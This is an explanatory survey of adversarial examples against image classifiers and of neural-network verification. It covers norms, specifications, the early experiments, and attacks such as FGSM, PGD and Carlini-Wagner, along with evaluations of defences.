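# Adversarial perturbations of deep neural networks and the verification of their other unexpected properties

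## Neural networks, perturbations and specifications

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that a neural network classifies correctly, chosen to make the network misclassify it. The changed input is called an adversarial example. In image recognition, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep networks in 2013, Goodfellow and colleagues produced it with much less computation in 2014, and a large literature followed. Some of it develops attacks, which search for perturbations. Researchers in automated reasoning, the field that builds programs for proving theorems and checking other programs, try to prove that no perturbation of a stated size changes a network's classification. They apply the same methods to other properties, such as whether a collision-avoidance network always turns an aircraft away from an intruder.

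The effect is puzzling because the networks do well on tests. Test accuracy is the share of held-out inputs that a network classifies correctly. Nobody chose those inputs to fool the network, so test accuracy does not measure how it performs on the worst input a short distance from any of them. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers built to resist perturbations, reports accuracy on both original and perturbed images. Its top-ranked network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, classifies 93.68% of the original test images correctly. When AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, perturbs the images first, the figure drops to 73.71%. So for about one test image in five, the network classifies the original correctly but gets a slightly altered copy wrong, even though its designers tried to prevent such errors and added 300 million synthetic images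 to the training data. *VanillaBench* (2026) notes that researchers who propose a robust network now routinely report both figures, known as clean accuracy and robust accuracy.

### What a network computes

A feed-forward network is a function from one list of numbers to another, built in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. The usual choice in this literature is the ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. A whole layer therefore computes

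h = max(0, W·x + b),

where x is the layer's input, W the table of weights and b the list of constants. The last layer usually omits the ReLU. The textbook by Albarghouthi (2021), *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, starts from about the smallest possible case, f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), which gives 3 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1. A ReLU is piecewise linear, and so is any network made of weighted sums and ReLUs: as long as the same neurons stay on and the same neurons stay off, the network is a plain linear function. With n ReLUs there can be up to 2ⁿ such on-off patterns, which is where the difficulty of proving anything about a large network comes from.

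A classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the largest score. For MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the input is a 28 × 28 image, represented as 784 brightness values between 0 and 1, and the output is ten scores.

A toy classifier with a two-pixel input is small enough to check by hand. Its score for "left pixel brighter" is max(0, x₁ − x₂), and its score for "right pixel brighter" is max(0, x₂ − x₁). On the input (0.6, 0.5), the scores are 0.1 and 0, so the classifier outputs "left".

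Nobody writes the weights of a real network by hand. Training starts from random weights and lowers a loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions are on a set of labelled examples:

J(θ) = (1/m) · Σ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ).

Here θ stands for all the weights, the sum runs over the m training examples, and L is the penalty for the prediction on input xᵢ when the correct label is yᵢ. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, computes the direction in which J rises fastest, moves θ a small step the other way, and repeats. In practice, each step estimates that direction from a random batch of examples.

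The formula is an average over the examples, so, as Albarghouthi points out, no term in it rewards robustness. A network that classifies the training images correctly can reach a very low loss even if it misclassifies inputs right next to each one. To train for robustness, one has to replace L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) in the sum with its worst case, the maximum of L(θ, z, yᵢ) over all inputs z within a small distance of xᵢ. Training on this objective is called adversarial training. The maximum is hard to compute, so training programs estimate it from below with an attack or from above with the bounding methods that verifiers use.

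### Measuring a perturbation

A norm measures how small a perturbation v is. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any one pixel, max |vᵢ|. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of v, √(Σ vᵢ²). The points (1, 2) and (2, 4) differ by (−1, −2), so their L-infinity distance is 2 and their L2 distance is √5, about 2.24.

The two norms can measure the same change to a 784-pixel image very differently. If every pixel gets brighter by 0.1, the change has an L-infinity size of 0.1 but an L2 size of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. If a single black pixel turns white, the change has size 1 in both norms. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 therefore allows the overall brightening but not the white pixel, while an L2 limit of 1 does the reverse. Raising the L-infinity limit to 1 to allow the white pixel would be useless, as Albarghouthi points out, because that limit also allows the all-black and all-white images.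 A perturbation size, usually written epsilon (ε), means little unless one knows which norm it refers to.

Neither norm captures what a person means by two images looking alike. A slight rotation of a digit, for example, changes many pixels by a lot. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, ask whether an image and a crop of it should count as similar, and whether two sentences that differ by one synonym should. Neither question can be settled with a norm. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, explain that researchers use small norm balls because human observers agree that everything inside a small enough ball deserves the same label. They add that the region deserving that label is presumably larger and less regular in shape.

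### Specifications, local and global

A specification has two parts: a precondition, which says which inputs it concerns, and a postcondition, which says what must be true of the outputs. Albarghouthi writes it in a notation that computer scientists have used for ordinary programs since 1969:

{ precondition } r ← f(x) { postcondition }

One reads it as: for every x that meets the precondition, the output r = f(x) meets the postcondition. A counterexample is a concrete input that meets the precondition and breaks the postcondition. Local robustness around an image c with correct label y is one instance:

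{ ‖x − c‖∞ ≤ ε } r ← f(x) { class(r) = y }

For the two-pixel classifier at (0.6, 0.5), both answers can be worked out by hand. A perturbation of L-infinity size ε can lower x₁ by at most ε and raise x₂ by at most ε, so x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.04, this lower bound is 0.02, which is positive, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the square. With ε = 0.06, the input (0.54, 0.56) is a counterexample.

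A verifier is a program that does this for real networks: it tries either to prove the property or to return a counterexample. A sound verifier never declares a property proved when it is false. A complete one settles every question it accepts, given enough time. (Definitions of completeness vary a little. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls an algorithm complete if it recognises every true property as true.)

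We can't specify the whole task, though that would be better, because nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat. That is also why we use a learned network. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) saw the same obstacle to a general specification language, because a model that learns directly from samples comes with no specification. We can instead state partial properties, which are things that any acceptable network should do or avoid.

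The precondition of local robustness covers a small region around one known input, while a global property covers the whole input domain. Boetius and Leue (2023) explain in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* why extending robustness from local to global is not straightforward. The correct label is known around a fixed image, so one run of the network is enough to check a suspected counterexample. An arbitrary input has no reference label, so a counterexample must be a pair of nearby inputs, and checking it requires comparing the network's runs on both.

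Requiring any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same class is too strict a definition of robustness, because only a network that gives every image the same class can satisfy it. One can move from any image to any other in steps shorter than ε, and under this definition the class cannot change at any step. Boetius and Leue describe two alternatives. One limits how much the scores can differ between neighbouring inputs but lets the class change. The other gives the network an extra output meaning "not robust here" and exempts any pair in which either input receives it.

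Until recently, VNN-LIB, the standard file format for specifications, could not express such comparisons directly. In version 1.0, a specification could describe only a single run of one network. To compare two runs, or a network with its compressed copy, users had to merge the models into one artificial network, so the network they verified differed from the ones they deployed. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version in which one specification can refer to several networks and to several runs of the same network.

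### Where the call for verification came from

Attempts to give guarantees about neural networks are older than adversarial examples. In *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018) date the first attempts to the early 2000s and trace most of them to avionics, where engineers wanted to use networks and needed assurance about them. They credit Pulina and Tacchella (2010) with the first automated verification. That system handled networks with one hidden layer and, according to Goodfellow and Papernot, fewer than a dozen hidden units. Leofante and colleagues say the adversarial findings "refueled" this work by showing that even the best deep networks could be unstable under minimal changes.

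Two of the four had written the 2010 system, so they had some stake in the story, but their argument does not depend on it. They cite a talk by the computer scientist Percy Liang at the 2018 AAAI conference for the point that the usual assessment measures only accuracy, and so encourages behaviour that is good on average. Accuracy leaves out other important properties, and attackers can exploit the gaps.

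Leofante and colleagues also sorted the properties that researchers had tried to prove into invariance (inputs that meet a precondition give outputs that meet a postcondition), invertibility (which inputs, if any, could produce a given output) and equivalence (two networks agree). In their table of the literature, nearly every entry concerns invariance, two papers treat invertibility, and one treats equivalence. They thought this neglect mattered because a proof that a small network is equivalent to a large one would let engineers run the small one and save memory and energy.

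Two years later Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella (2020), in *NeVer 2.0*, cited that list when they argued for a wider set of tools. They pointed to adversarial perturbations and "other less-investigated, but possibly significant properties", and concluded that there is a strong need for tools to analyse deep networks and possibly repair them. The verification tools they surveyed only gave a verdict, so engineers still had to fix any fault that a counterexample revealed. Their prototype combined training, pruning and verification, with a basic form of repair that retrains the network on the counterexamples a verifier finds.

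Among other things, the 2018 paper called for common standards and shared benchmarks. VNN-LIB is now such a standard, and an annual competition has run since 2020, with eleven teams submitting verifiers to the latest round. But Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the deep-learning systems going into use largely lack formal guarantees.

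### What each kind of evidence can establish

A counterexample proves that a failure exists. Anyone can check it by running the network on the input, whether the input came from a theorem prover or a lucky guess. The competition's rules rely on this. When two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must prove it by supplying an input, and the organisers run the network on that input. However, a counterexample does not limit how many other failures there may be. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that an engineer who finds n failing inputs knows that at least n exist, but security requires confidence that at most n do.

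A failed search does not establish that upper bound. Goodfellow and Papernot observe that a network that withstands the fast gradient sign method, a quick attack, may still fall to slower attacks based on numerical optimisation. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark about ordinary software that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." The second-ranked network on RobustBench keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under a different attack. One benchmark in the 2026 competition contains planted counterexamples that standard searches miss.

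Statistical learning theory gives an upper bound that the error rate on new inputs is unlikely to exceed. But the bound typically assumes that these inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, which need not be true of inputs chosen by an attacker. It is also often too loose for engineers to use.

A proof from a sound verifier rules out every counterexample within the precondition. At a given ε, the true share of test images that a network classifies correctly and robustly therefore lies between its certified accuracy (the share with a proof) and its robust accuracy (the share that survived an attack). The proof establishes nothing about inputs outside the precondition, which can be very small. Geng and colleagues found that on MNIST, even proofs for the neighbourhoods of all the training images would cover 0% of the test images. A new handwritten digit is typically further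 from its nearest training image than an adversarial example is, so no correct proof for that image's neighbourhood can cover the new digit. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) calls the practice of specifying by neighbourhoods "extremely overfitted".

Geng and colleagues proposed defining the precondition as all inputs that switch a chosen set of the network's neurons on and another set off. Such a pattern, taken from the training images of one digit, covered up to 84% of the test images, and a verifier could prove that the network classifies every input with the pattern as that digit. This is a large gain in coverage, but the specification now comes from the network under examination. If the network has learned something wrong, the pattern can include the error. The paper shows a test image labelled 7 that matches the proved pattern for the digit 1.

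The mathematical object that a verifier analyzes can also differ from the deployed system. Verifiers often treat a network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed program computes with rounded ones, as Roy and colleagues point out. The network is also usually one component among several. In Albarghouthi's example of a self-driving car, video passes through layers of encoding before it reaches the network, and the network's output passes through control software before it reaches the wheels.

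A verifier cannot determine whether the precondition describes situations that the system will actually meet. Goodfellow and Papernot doubt that anyone could list all the future inputs near which a classifier ought to be stable, and Albarghouthi holds that writing the specification is harder than verifying it. Evidence about whether the precondition fits comes from observing which inputs systems receive in use and which failures do harm, including failures that begin in a camera or a controller. An accident is a counterexample for the whole system. A record without accidents is weaker evidence because, like a failed attack, it covers only the conditions that have come up so far.

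## The experiments that first found adversarial perturbations

People fooled trained classifiers with small, deliberate changes years before anyone tried to fool a deep network this way. Spammers misspelled words that filters associated with spam and added words common in legitimate mail. Dalvi and colleagues studied the practice in 2004, and Lowd and Meek followed soon afterwards. The filters they examined were linear, meaning that they scored an email by adding up the weights of its words. An attacker could therefore fool them by changing a few of the most heavily weighted words. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli count these altered emails as the first adversarial examples against linear spam filters.

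Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would hold up better. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear support vector machine, a type of classifier that was popular before deep networks. But they had used a strategy suited to linear classifiers. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (published in 2013, posted online in 2017), designed one for nonlinear classifiers too. If g(x) is the score by which a detector judges a file malicious, the attacker solves

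minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max,

where x₀ is the original file and d counts the changes. They solved this by gradient descent on the input, leaving the weights alone. Since removing content from a PDF tends to corrupt it, they allowed themselves only to add keywords. Five to ten additions almost always got a file past a linear support vector machine. Neural networks resisted the plain version of the attack, because their score is nearly flat far from the decision boundary and the descent had no slope to follow. An extra term that pulled the file towards known legitimate files largely solved that problem.

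They also attacked detectors whose weights they did not use. They trained a substitute on only 100 files, which they labelled by querying the target detector, then attacked the substitute. The resulting files evaded the target almost as often as files made with full knowledge of it. Biggio and Roli call this the first experiment to show transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one classifier to fool another.

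Biggio co-wrote both papers and so has a stake in the question of priority, but the dates support the claim that the field did not begin with deep networks. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing adversarial examples in image classification. But Biggio and colleagues had already made a linear classifier classify a handwritten 3 as a 7, though the changes were plainly visible. Szegedy and colleagues showed that the change could be almost invisible in deep image networks.

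### The smallest change that alters a classification

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had not set out to study security. By Biggio and Roli's account, they wanted to find out which features of an image a network had learned to rely on, and so they looked for the smallest change that would move the image into another class. They expected the object or its background to change visibly. (The same paper also reports that individual neurons are no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons.)

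For an image x with m pixel values and a wrong class l, they posed the problem

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

Here r is the perturbation and f(x + r) is the class that the network assigns to the changed image. The last condition keeps every pixel within the range of a real image. Solving this exactly is hard in general, so they replaced the requirement that the class be l with a penalty:

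minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The loss is small when the network assigns a high probability to class l. The weight c determines how strongly distance from the original image x is penalised. If c is too large, the search stays close to x and never reaches the wrong class, and if c is too small, it reaches the wrong class but moves further than necessary. They therefore solved the problem for a range of values of c, using box-constrained L-BFGS each time. This optimisation method estimates the curvature of the loss from its recent steps and keeps each variable within fixed limits. The paper describes the goal as finding the "minimum" c that works, which is puzzling, since a smaller c penalises distance less. Carlini and Wagner restate it more clearly as a search for the c that gives the closest adversarial example.

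This method would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). A neural network's loss is not convex, so the search can return a perturbation longer than necessary. That perturbation still causes a misclassification, but the length of r is only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error.

Szegedy and colleagues ran the search on very different classifiers. For MNIST, they used linear classifiers, networks with two hidden layers, and a classifier built on an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input. For photographs, they used AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, and a network with about a billion weights trained on some 10 million unlabeled YouTube images. They report finding a close adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network. They made AlexNet classify randomly chosen photographs as "ostrich" with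 an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

Distortion here means the root-mean-square change per pixel. Multiplying it by √784 = 28 gives the L2 size of a perturbation of an MNIST image. The two networks with hidden layers had test errors of about 1.6%, and the average distortion needed to fool them on every training image was 0.058 for one and 0.065 for the other. For a linear classifier with 7.4% test error, it was 0.062, so the networks were about as easy to fool despite being more accurate. A linear classifier trained with an extreme penalty on large weights required more distortion, 0.14, but it misclassified 20% of the ordinary test images.

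Random noise had far less effect. Szegedy and colleagues show digits with an adversarial distortion of about 0.06, which a person can read easily but the network misclassified every time. They also show digits with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, roughly sixteen times as large. These are hardly legible, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Its accuracy on the adversarial digits was 0% because the search continued until each image was misclassified. The discovery was that such small distortions were enough, when random noise many times larger left half the answers correct. Testing these networks by adding random noise to images would have had little chance of revealing these failures.

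### Perturbations that fool a second network

To test whether each perturbation exploits an accident of one training run, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, while B had hidden layers of 123 and 456 neurons. All three networks misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test images. The researchers then made adversarial versions of the test images for each network and tested the other two on them. They repeated the test after enlarging every perturbation to a distortion of 0.1 while keeping its direction.

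| Change to the test images | Distortion | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made for C, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
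| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, the perturbations made for A caused C to misclassify 5.9% of the images, against 2.4% for noise. A small effect is expected, because a minimal perturbation only just crosses A's decision boundary, and C's boundary need not be in exactly the same place. When the same perturbations were enlarged, C misclassified 43% of the images, against 2.7% for noise of that size. C was trained on none of A's training images, so the direction of the perturbations must depend on something that the two halves of the training data have in common.

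Sharing training images mattered more than sharing a layout. B had different layers from A but was trained on the same images, and A's enlarged perturbations fooled it 98% of the time. The rates also varied considerably, with C's perturbations causing 27% errors on A and A's causing 43% on C. The experiment involved three small networks, each trained once, so the exact percentages matter less than the gap between every enlarged perturbation and noise of the same size.

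Another test used different kinds of classifier trained on the same images. Perturbations made for the heavily penalised linear classifier, with an average distortion of 0.14, made one of the hidden-layer networks misclassify 48.1% of the training images. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused a 5% error rate in the same network. Perturbations made for a simple model can therefore fool a more accurate one.

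### A bound on how far a network can amplify a change

Szegedy and colleagues also asked whether the weights of a network could show, without any search, how unstable it might be. A function φ has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

‖φ(x) − φ(x + r)‖ ≤ L·‖r‖ for every x and r.

L is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. In a ReLU layer, max(0, W·x + b), adding b shifts all inputs equally, and the ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. Any stretching therefore comes from W, and the layer's constant is at most the operator norm of W, the largest factor by which W lengthens any vector. A change can grow at each layer, so the product of the layers' bounds is an upper bound for the whole network. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) write in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that, to the best of their knowledge, this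 was the first upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a neural network.

The individual bounds for AlexNet's eight layers of weights ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. This does not prove that AlexNet has adversarial examples, because the product assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, which may not be true. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a bound of 10, so the product is 100, but together the two layers return any positive input unchanged and have a true Lipschitz constant of 1.

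In trained networks, too, the directions of greatest stretch tend not to line up. Scaman and Virmaux analysed an idealised case in which each layer stretches one random direction far more than the rest. The product then overestimates the constant by a factor of about π for each activation layer, or roughly 100 for a network with five layers of weights. They also proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two layers, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

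A small bound does rule out failures. To overtake the winning class, a rival must close the gap between their scores. If the output moves by an L2 distance t, the gap can shrink by at most √2·t, because the most efficient change lowers one score and raises the other equally. So no perturbation can change the class if its L2 size is less than

(winning score − next score) / (√2·L).

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial centred on a general version of this formula. With a gap of 2 and L = 1, the formula guarantees that the class will not change for perturbations up to size 1.41. With the same gap and AlexNet's figure of 790,000 for L, the guarantee covers only perturbations up to about 0.000002, which makes it useless in practice.

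Szegedy and colleagues suggested adding a penalty on the bounds during training. Later researchers built networks in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the product of these constants is also at most 1. Brau and colleagues explain that training must also push the scores far enough apart, because a low constant is not enough by itself. For years such networks lagged behind on large image collections. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them to between one and two billion weights and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by up to 8% at an L2 size of 1. The approach does not carry over directly to transformers, the networks behind current language models. Their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, so these layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

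### Many small changes that add up

The Lipschitz bound limits a perturbation's effect, but it does not explain why the effect is large in practice or why perturbations transfer. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, too improbable to appear in a test set but scattered so densely that one lies near almost every image. They compared these examples to the rational numbers among the reals. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Szegedy, his earlier co-author Goodfellow, and Jonathon Shlens argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions.

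A linear classifier computes a score w·x. If a perturbation η is added, the score becomes w·x + w·η. Suppose that no pixel may change by more than ε. The perturbation that raises the score most moves each pixel by the full ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. If there are n pixels and the average size of a weight is m, the score rises by

ε·m·n.

The L-infinity size of the perturbation is ε regardless of the number of pixels, but its effect on the score grows with that number. Reversing the sign of the change to every pixel lowers the score by as much as the original perturbation raises it.

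Suppose an image has 784 pixels, each with a weight of +0.05 or −0.05, and each pixel can change by ε = 0.1 in either direction. Each pixel can lower the score by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, but if all the changes are aligned to lower it, the total is 784 × 0.005 = 3.92. A score of +2 would become −1.92, which changes the class if the classifier decides by the score's sign. If a coin toss decides each pixel's direction instead, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. The two perturbations have the same L-infinity and L2 sizes, but the aligned one typically has 28 times the effect. With four times as many pixels and weights of the same size, the aligned perturbation would change the score by 15.68, and the random one typically by only 0.28.

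Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that linear classifiers tolerate random noise larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of input dimensions. They offered this to explain why Szegedy and colleagues had found networks more robust to noise than to adversarial perturbations. The sizes are comparable, since on MNIST the square root is 28 and noise about sixteen times the adversarial distortion left half the answers correct. Deep networks are not linear, but Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, later found a roughly linear relation between the size of the noise tolerated and that of the smallest adversarial perturbation in several of them.

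Goodfellow and colleagues gave a reason to expect this. Designers choose units such as the ReLU because networks made from them are nearly linear over wide regions and therefore easy to train. Even the older sigmoid units, which flatten out for large inputs, need careful tuning to stay in their nearly linear range.

### The fast gradient sign method

If a network is close to linear around an image, a single gradient should be enough to find a damaging perturbation. The fast gradient sign method computes

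x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J(θ, x, y) is the loss on the image x with correct label y, and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. It takes four steps:

1. Run the network on the image and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Work backwards through the network to find how the loss would respond to a slight increase in each pixel. Training uses the same computation, but to adjust the weights.
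3. Keep only the sign of each pixel's entry, +1 or −1.
4. Multiply the signs by ε and add the result to the image.

For the two-pixel classifier that compares left and right brightness, take the input (0.6, 0.5) with correct label "left" as an example. The loss rises when the left pixel gets darker and the right one gets brighter, so the gradient's signs are −1 and +1. With ε = 0.06, the method returns (0.54, 0.56), the counterexample found by hand earlier.

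For a linear classifier with two classes, no other perturbation within the same L-infinity limit does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. For a deep network, the method is only an approximation, because the gradient can change on the way from x to x′. It worked anyway:

| Classifier | Images | ε | Error rate | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
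|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A softmax classifier turns linear scores into probabilities for the ten classes. In a maxout network, each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so the network is piecewise linear. The maxout networks had a slightly lower error rate than the softmax classifier, but their wrong predictions had much higher confidence.

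An ε of 0.25 on MNIST is a quarter of the range from black to white, and a person would notice it. Goodfellow and colleagues justify it on the grounds that each pixel essentially records ink or no ink, so the digits remain easy to read. They had rescaled the CIFAR-10 images to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the ε of 0.1 there is not a tenth of the brightness range. An ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image, was enough to change the class that GoogLeNet, a large network for photographs, gave to an image.

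The fast gradient sign method is faster than the L-BFGS search but finds larger perturbations. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) compared both attacks with a new one, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest estimated boundary. On a CIFAR-10 network, the L-BFGS search took more than 50 seconds per image and the fast gradient sign method took 0.18 seconds. On the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks tested with it, the L-BFGS search found perturbations only 4% to 30% longer than the new attack's, so the distances that Szegedy and colleagues reported were probably not far from the true minimum.

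The fast gradient sign perturbations were about 3.5 to 25 times as long in the L2 norm as those Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found. Part of that gap arose because they used one ε per network, large enough to fool it on 90% of the images, so many images received a larger change than they needed. The fast gradient sign method is also designed for the L-infinity norm, and in that norm its perturbations were only two to three times as large. Still, an error rate measured with this method at a given ε can badly understate how many images have an adversarial example within that distance. Its main practical benefit was that it let researchers produce adversarial examples quickly enough to use them in training.

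Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude step as evidence for their explanation. They also moved an image in the direction of the computed signs and found that the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. If adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets, the errors would have been scattered. This finding also fits the transfer results. If the direction matters more than the exact end point, a second network with similar weights should fail on the same inputs, and a larger perturbation should make that failure more likely.

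Averaging the outputs of twelve maxout networks trained from different random starting points offered little protection. At ε = 0.25, perturbations designed for the whole group produced an error rate of 91.1%, and perturbations designed for just one member still produced 87.9%.

Goodfellow and colleagues then tested whether networks that misclassify the same input also give the same wrong answer, as they should if each resembles a linear classifier trained on the same data. They made adversarial examples for a maxout network and ran two other models on them: a softmax classifier and a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs near a learned centre and so is much less linear. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same class 84.6% of the time. When the maxout network and the radial basis function network were both wrong,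 they agreed 54.3% of the time. The hypothesis predicts lower agreement for the less linear model, but 54.3% is still high. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the radial basis function network also has a strong linear component, and acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain all of the mistakes that networks share.

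## What a failed attack shows about a defence

Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method in training straight away. In their version of adversarial training, the network minimises

½·J(θ, x, y) + ½·J(θ, x′, y),

where x′ is the adversarial example that the method makes from x. They recomputed x′ throughout training, so the examples always targeted the current weights. On MNIST, the network's error on fast gradient sign examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the error at 86.2% or higher.

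However, the 17.9% came from the one-step attack that the network had trained against. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) later trained networks on fast gradient sign examples with a large ε and found no resistance to a stronger attack. The networks had overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that a single step produces.

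When an attack fails, either there is no adversarial example within ε or the search missed it. Researchers who propose defences have often wrongly assumed that there was none. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed were ineffective.

### Repeating the gradient step

The stronger attack was projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps instead of one large one:

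xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, α is the step size and Π is the projection described in step 4:

1. Choose a random starting point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point.
3. Move each pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid brightness range, move it back to the nearest allowed value.
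5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then start again from another random point if there is time.

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.50, ε is 0.03 and α is 0.01. The random start puts the pixel at 0.52, and one upward step takes it to 0.53. The next step would take it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. Because the attack recomputes the gradient at every step, it can follow a loss that curves, whereas the fast gradient sign method uses only the gradient at the original image.

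Mądry and colleagues tested how much the result of projected gradient descent depends on the starting point. They ran the attack from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better. If so, a network that withstands projected gradient descent should withstand those attacks too. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist. The conjecture also assumes that the gradients are informative, and many defences had made them useless.

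### Defensive distillation

One such defence was defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016. It changes the softmax, the last step of a classifier, by dividing the scores z by a "temperature" T:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T).

The designer trains one network at a high temperature, such as 100, then trains a second network with the same architecture and temperature to reproduce the first one's probabilities. The second network runs at a temperature of 1 when in use. In the original tests, this defence cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

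Carlini and Wagner found that the L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues stopped because the gradient it used had become zero. A network trained with its scores divided by 100 learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. At T = 1 the scores are not divided, and the softmax saturates. With scores of 10 and 0, for example, the losing class has a probability of about 0.000045. With scores of 1,000 and 0, its probability is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero, and the gradient of the loss also becomes zero. The predicted class is the same in both cases.

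Carlini and Wagner's own attack avoids the softmax. For a target class t, it solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ ).

Z(x′) is the list of raw scores before the softmax. The function f is positive while another class scores higher than t, and it stops falling once t leads by κ. With κ = 0, the attack searches for the smallest change that reaches the target class, while a larger κ makes it search for a more confident mistake. The constant c multiplies the misclassification term here, whereas Szegedy and colleagues put it on the distance. The attack uses binary search to look for the smallest c that works. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, it writes the new image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w, which can take any value.

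Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of f, and the worst gave perturbations about three times as large as the best. Their attack then succeeded on every image they tried against distilled networks. In the original MNIST experiments, raising the temperature T from 1 to 100 had cut an older attack's success rate from 91% to 0.5%. Distillation did give some protection against the new attack, but far less than that 0.5% had suggested. For a randomly chosen target class, the average L2 size of the perturbation was 2.2 on MNIST, against 1.76 for an ordinary network, and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, against 0.33. Carlini and Wagner also found almost no correlation between T and the size of the perturbation needed, so raising the temperature had disabled the older attack without moving the adversarial examples further away.

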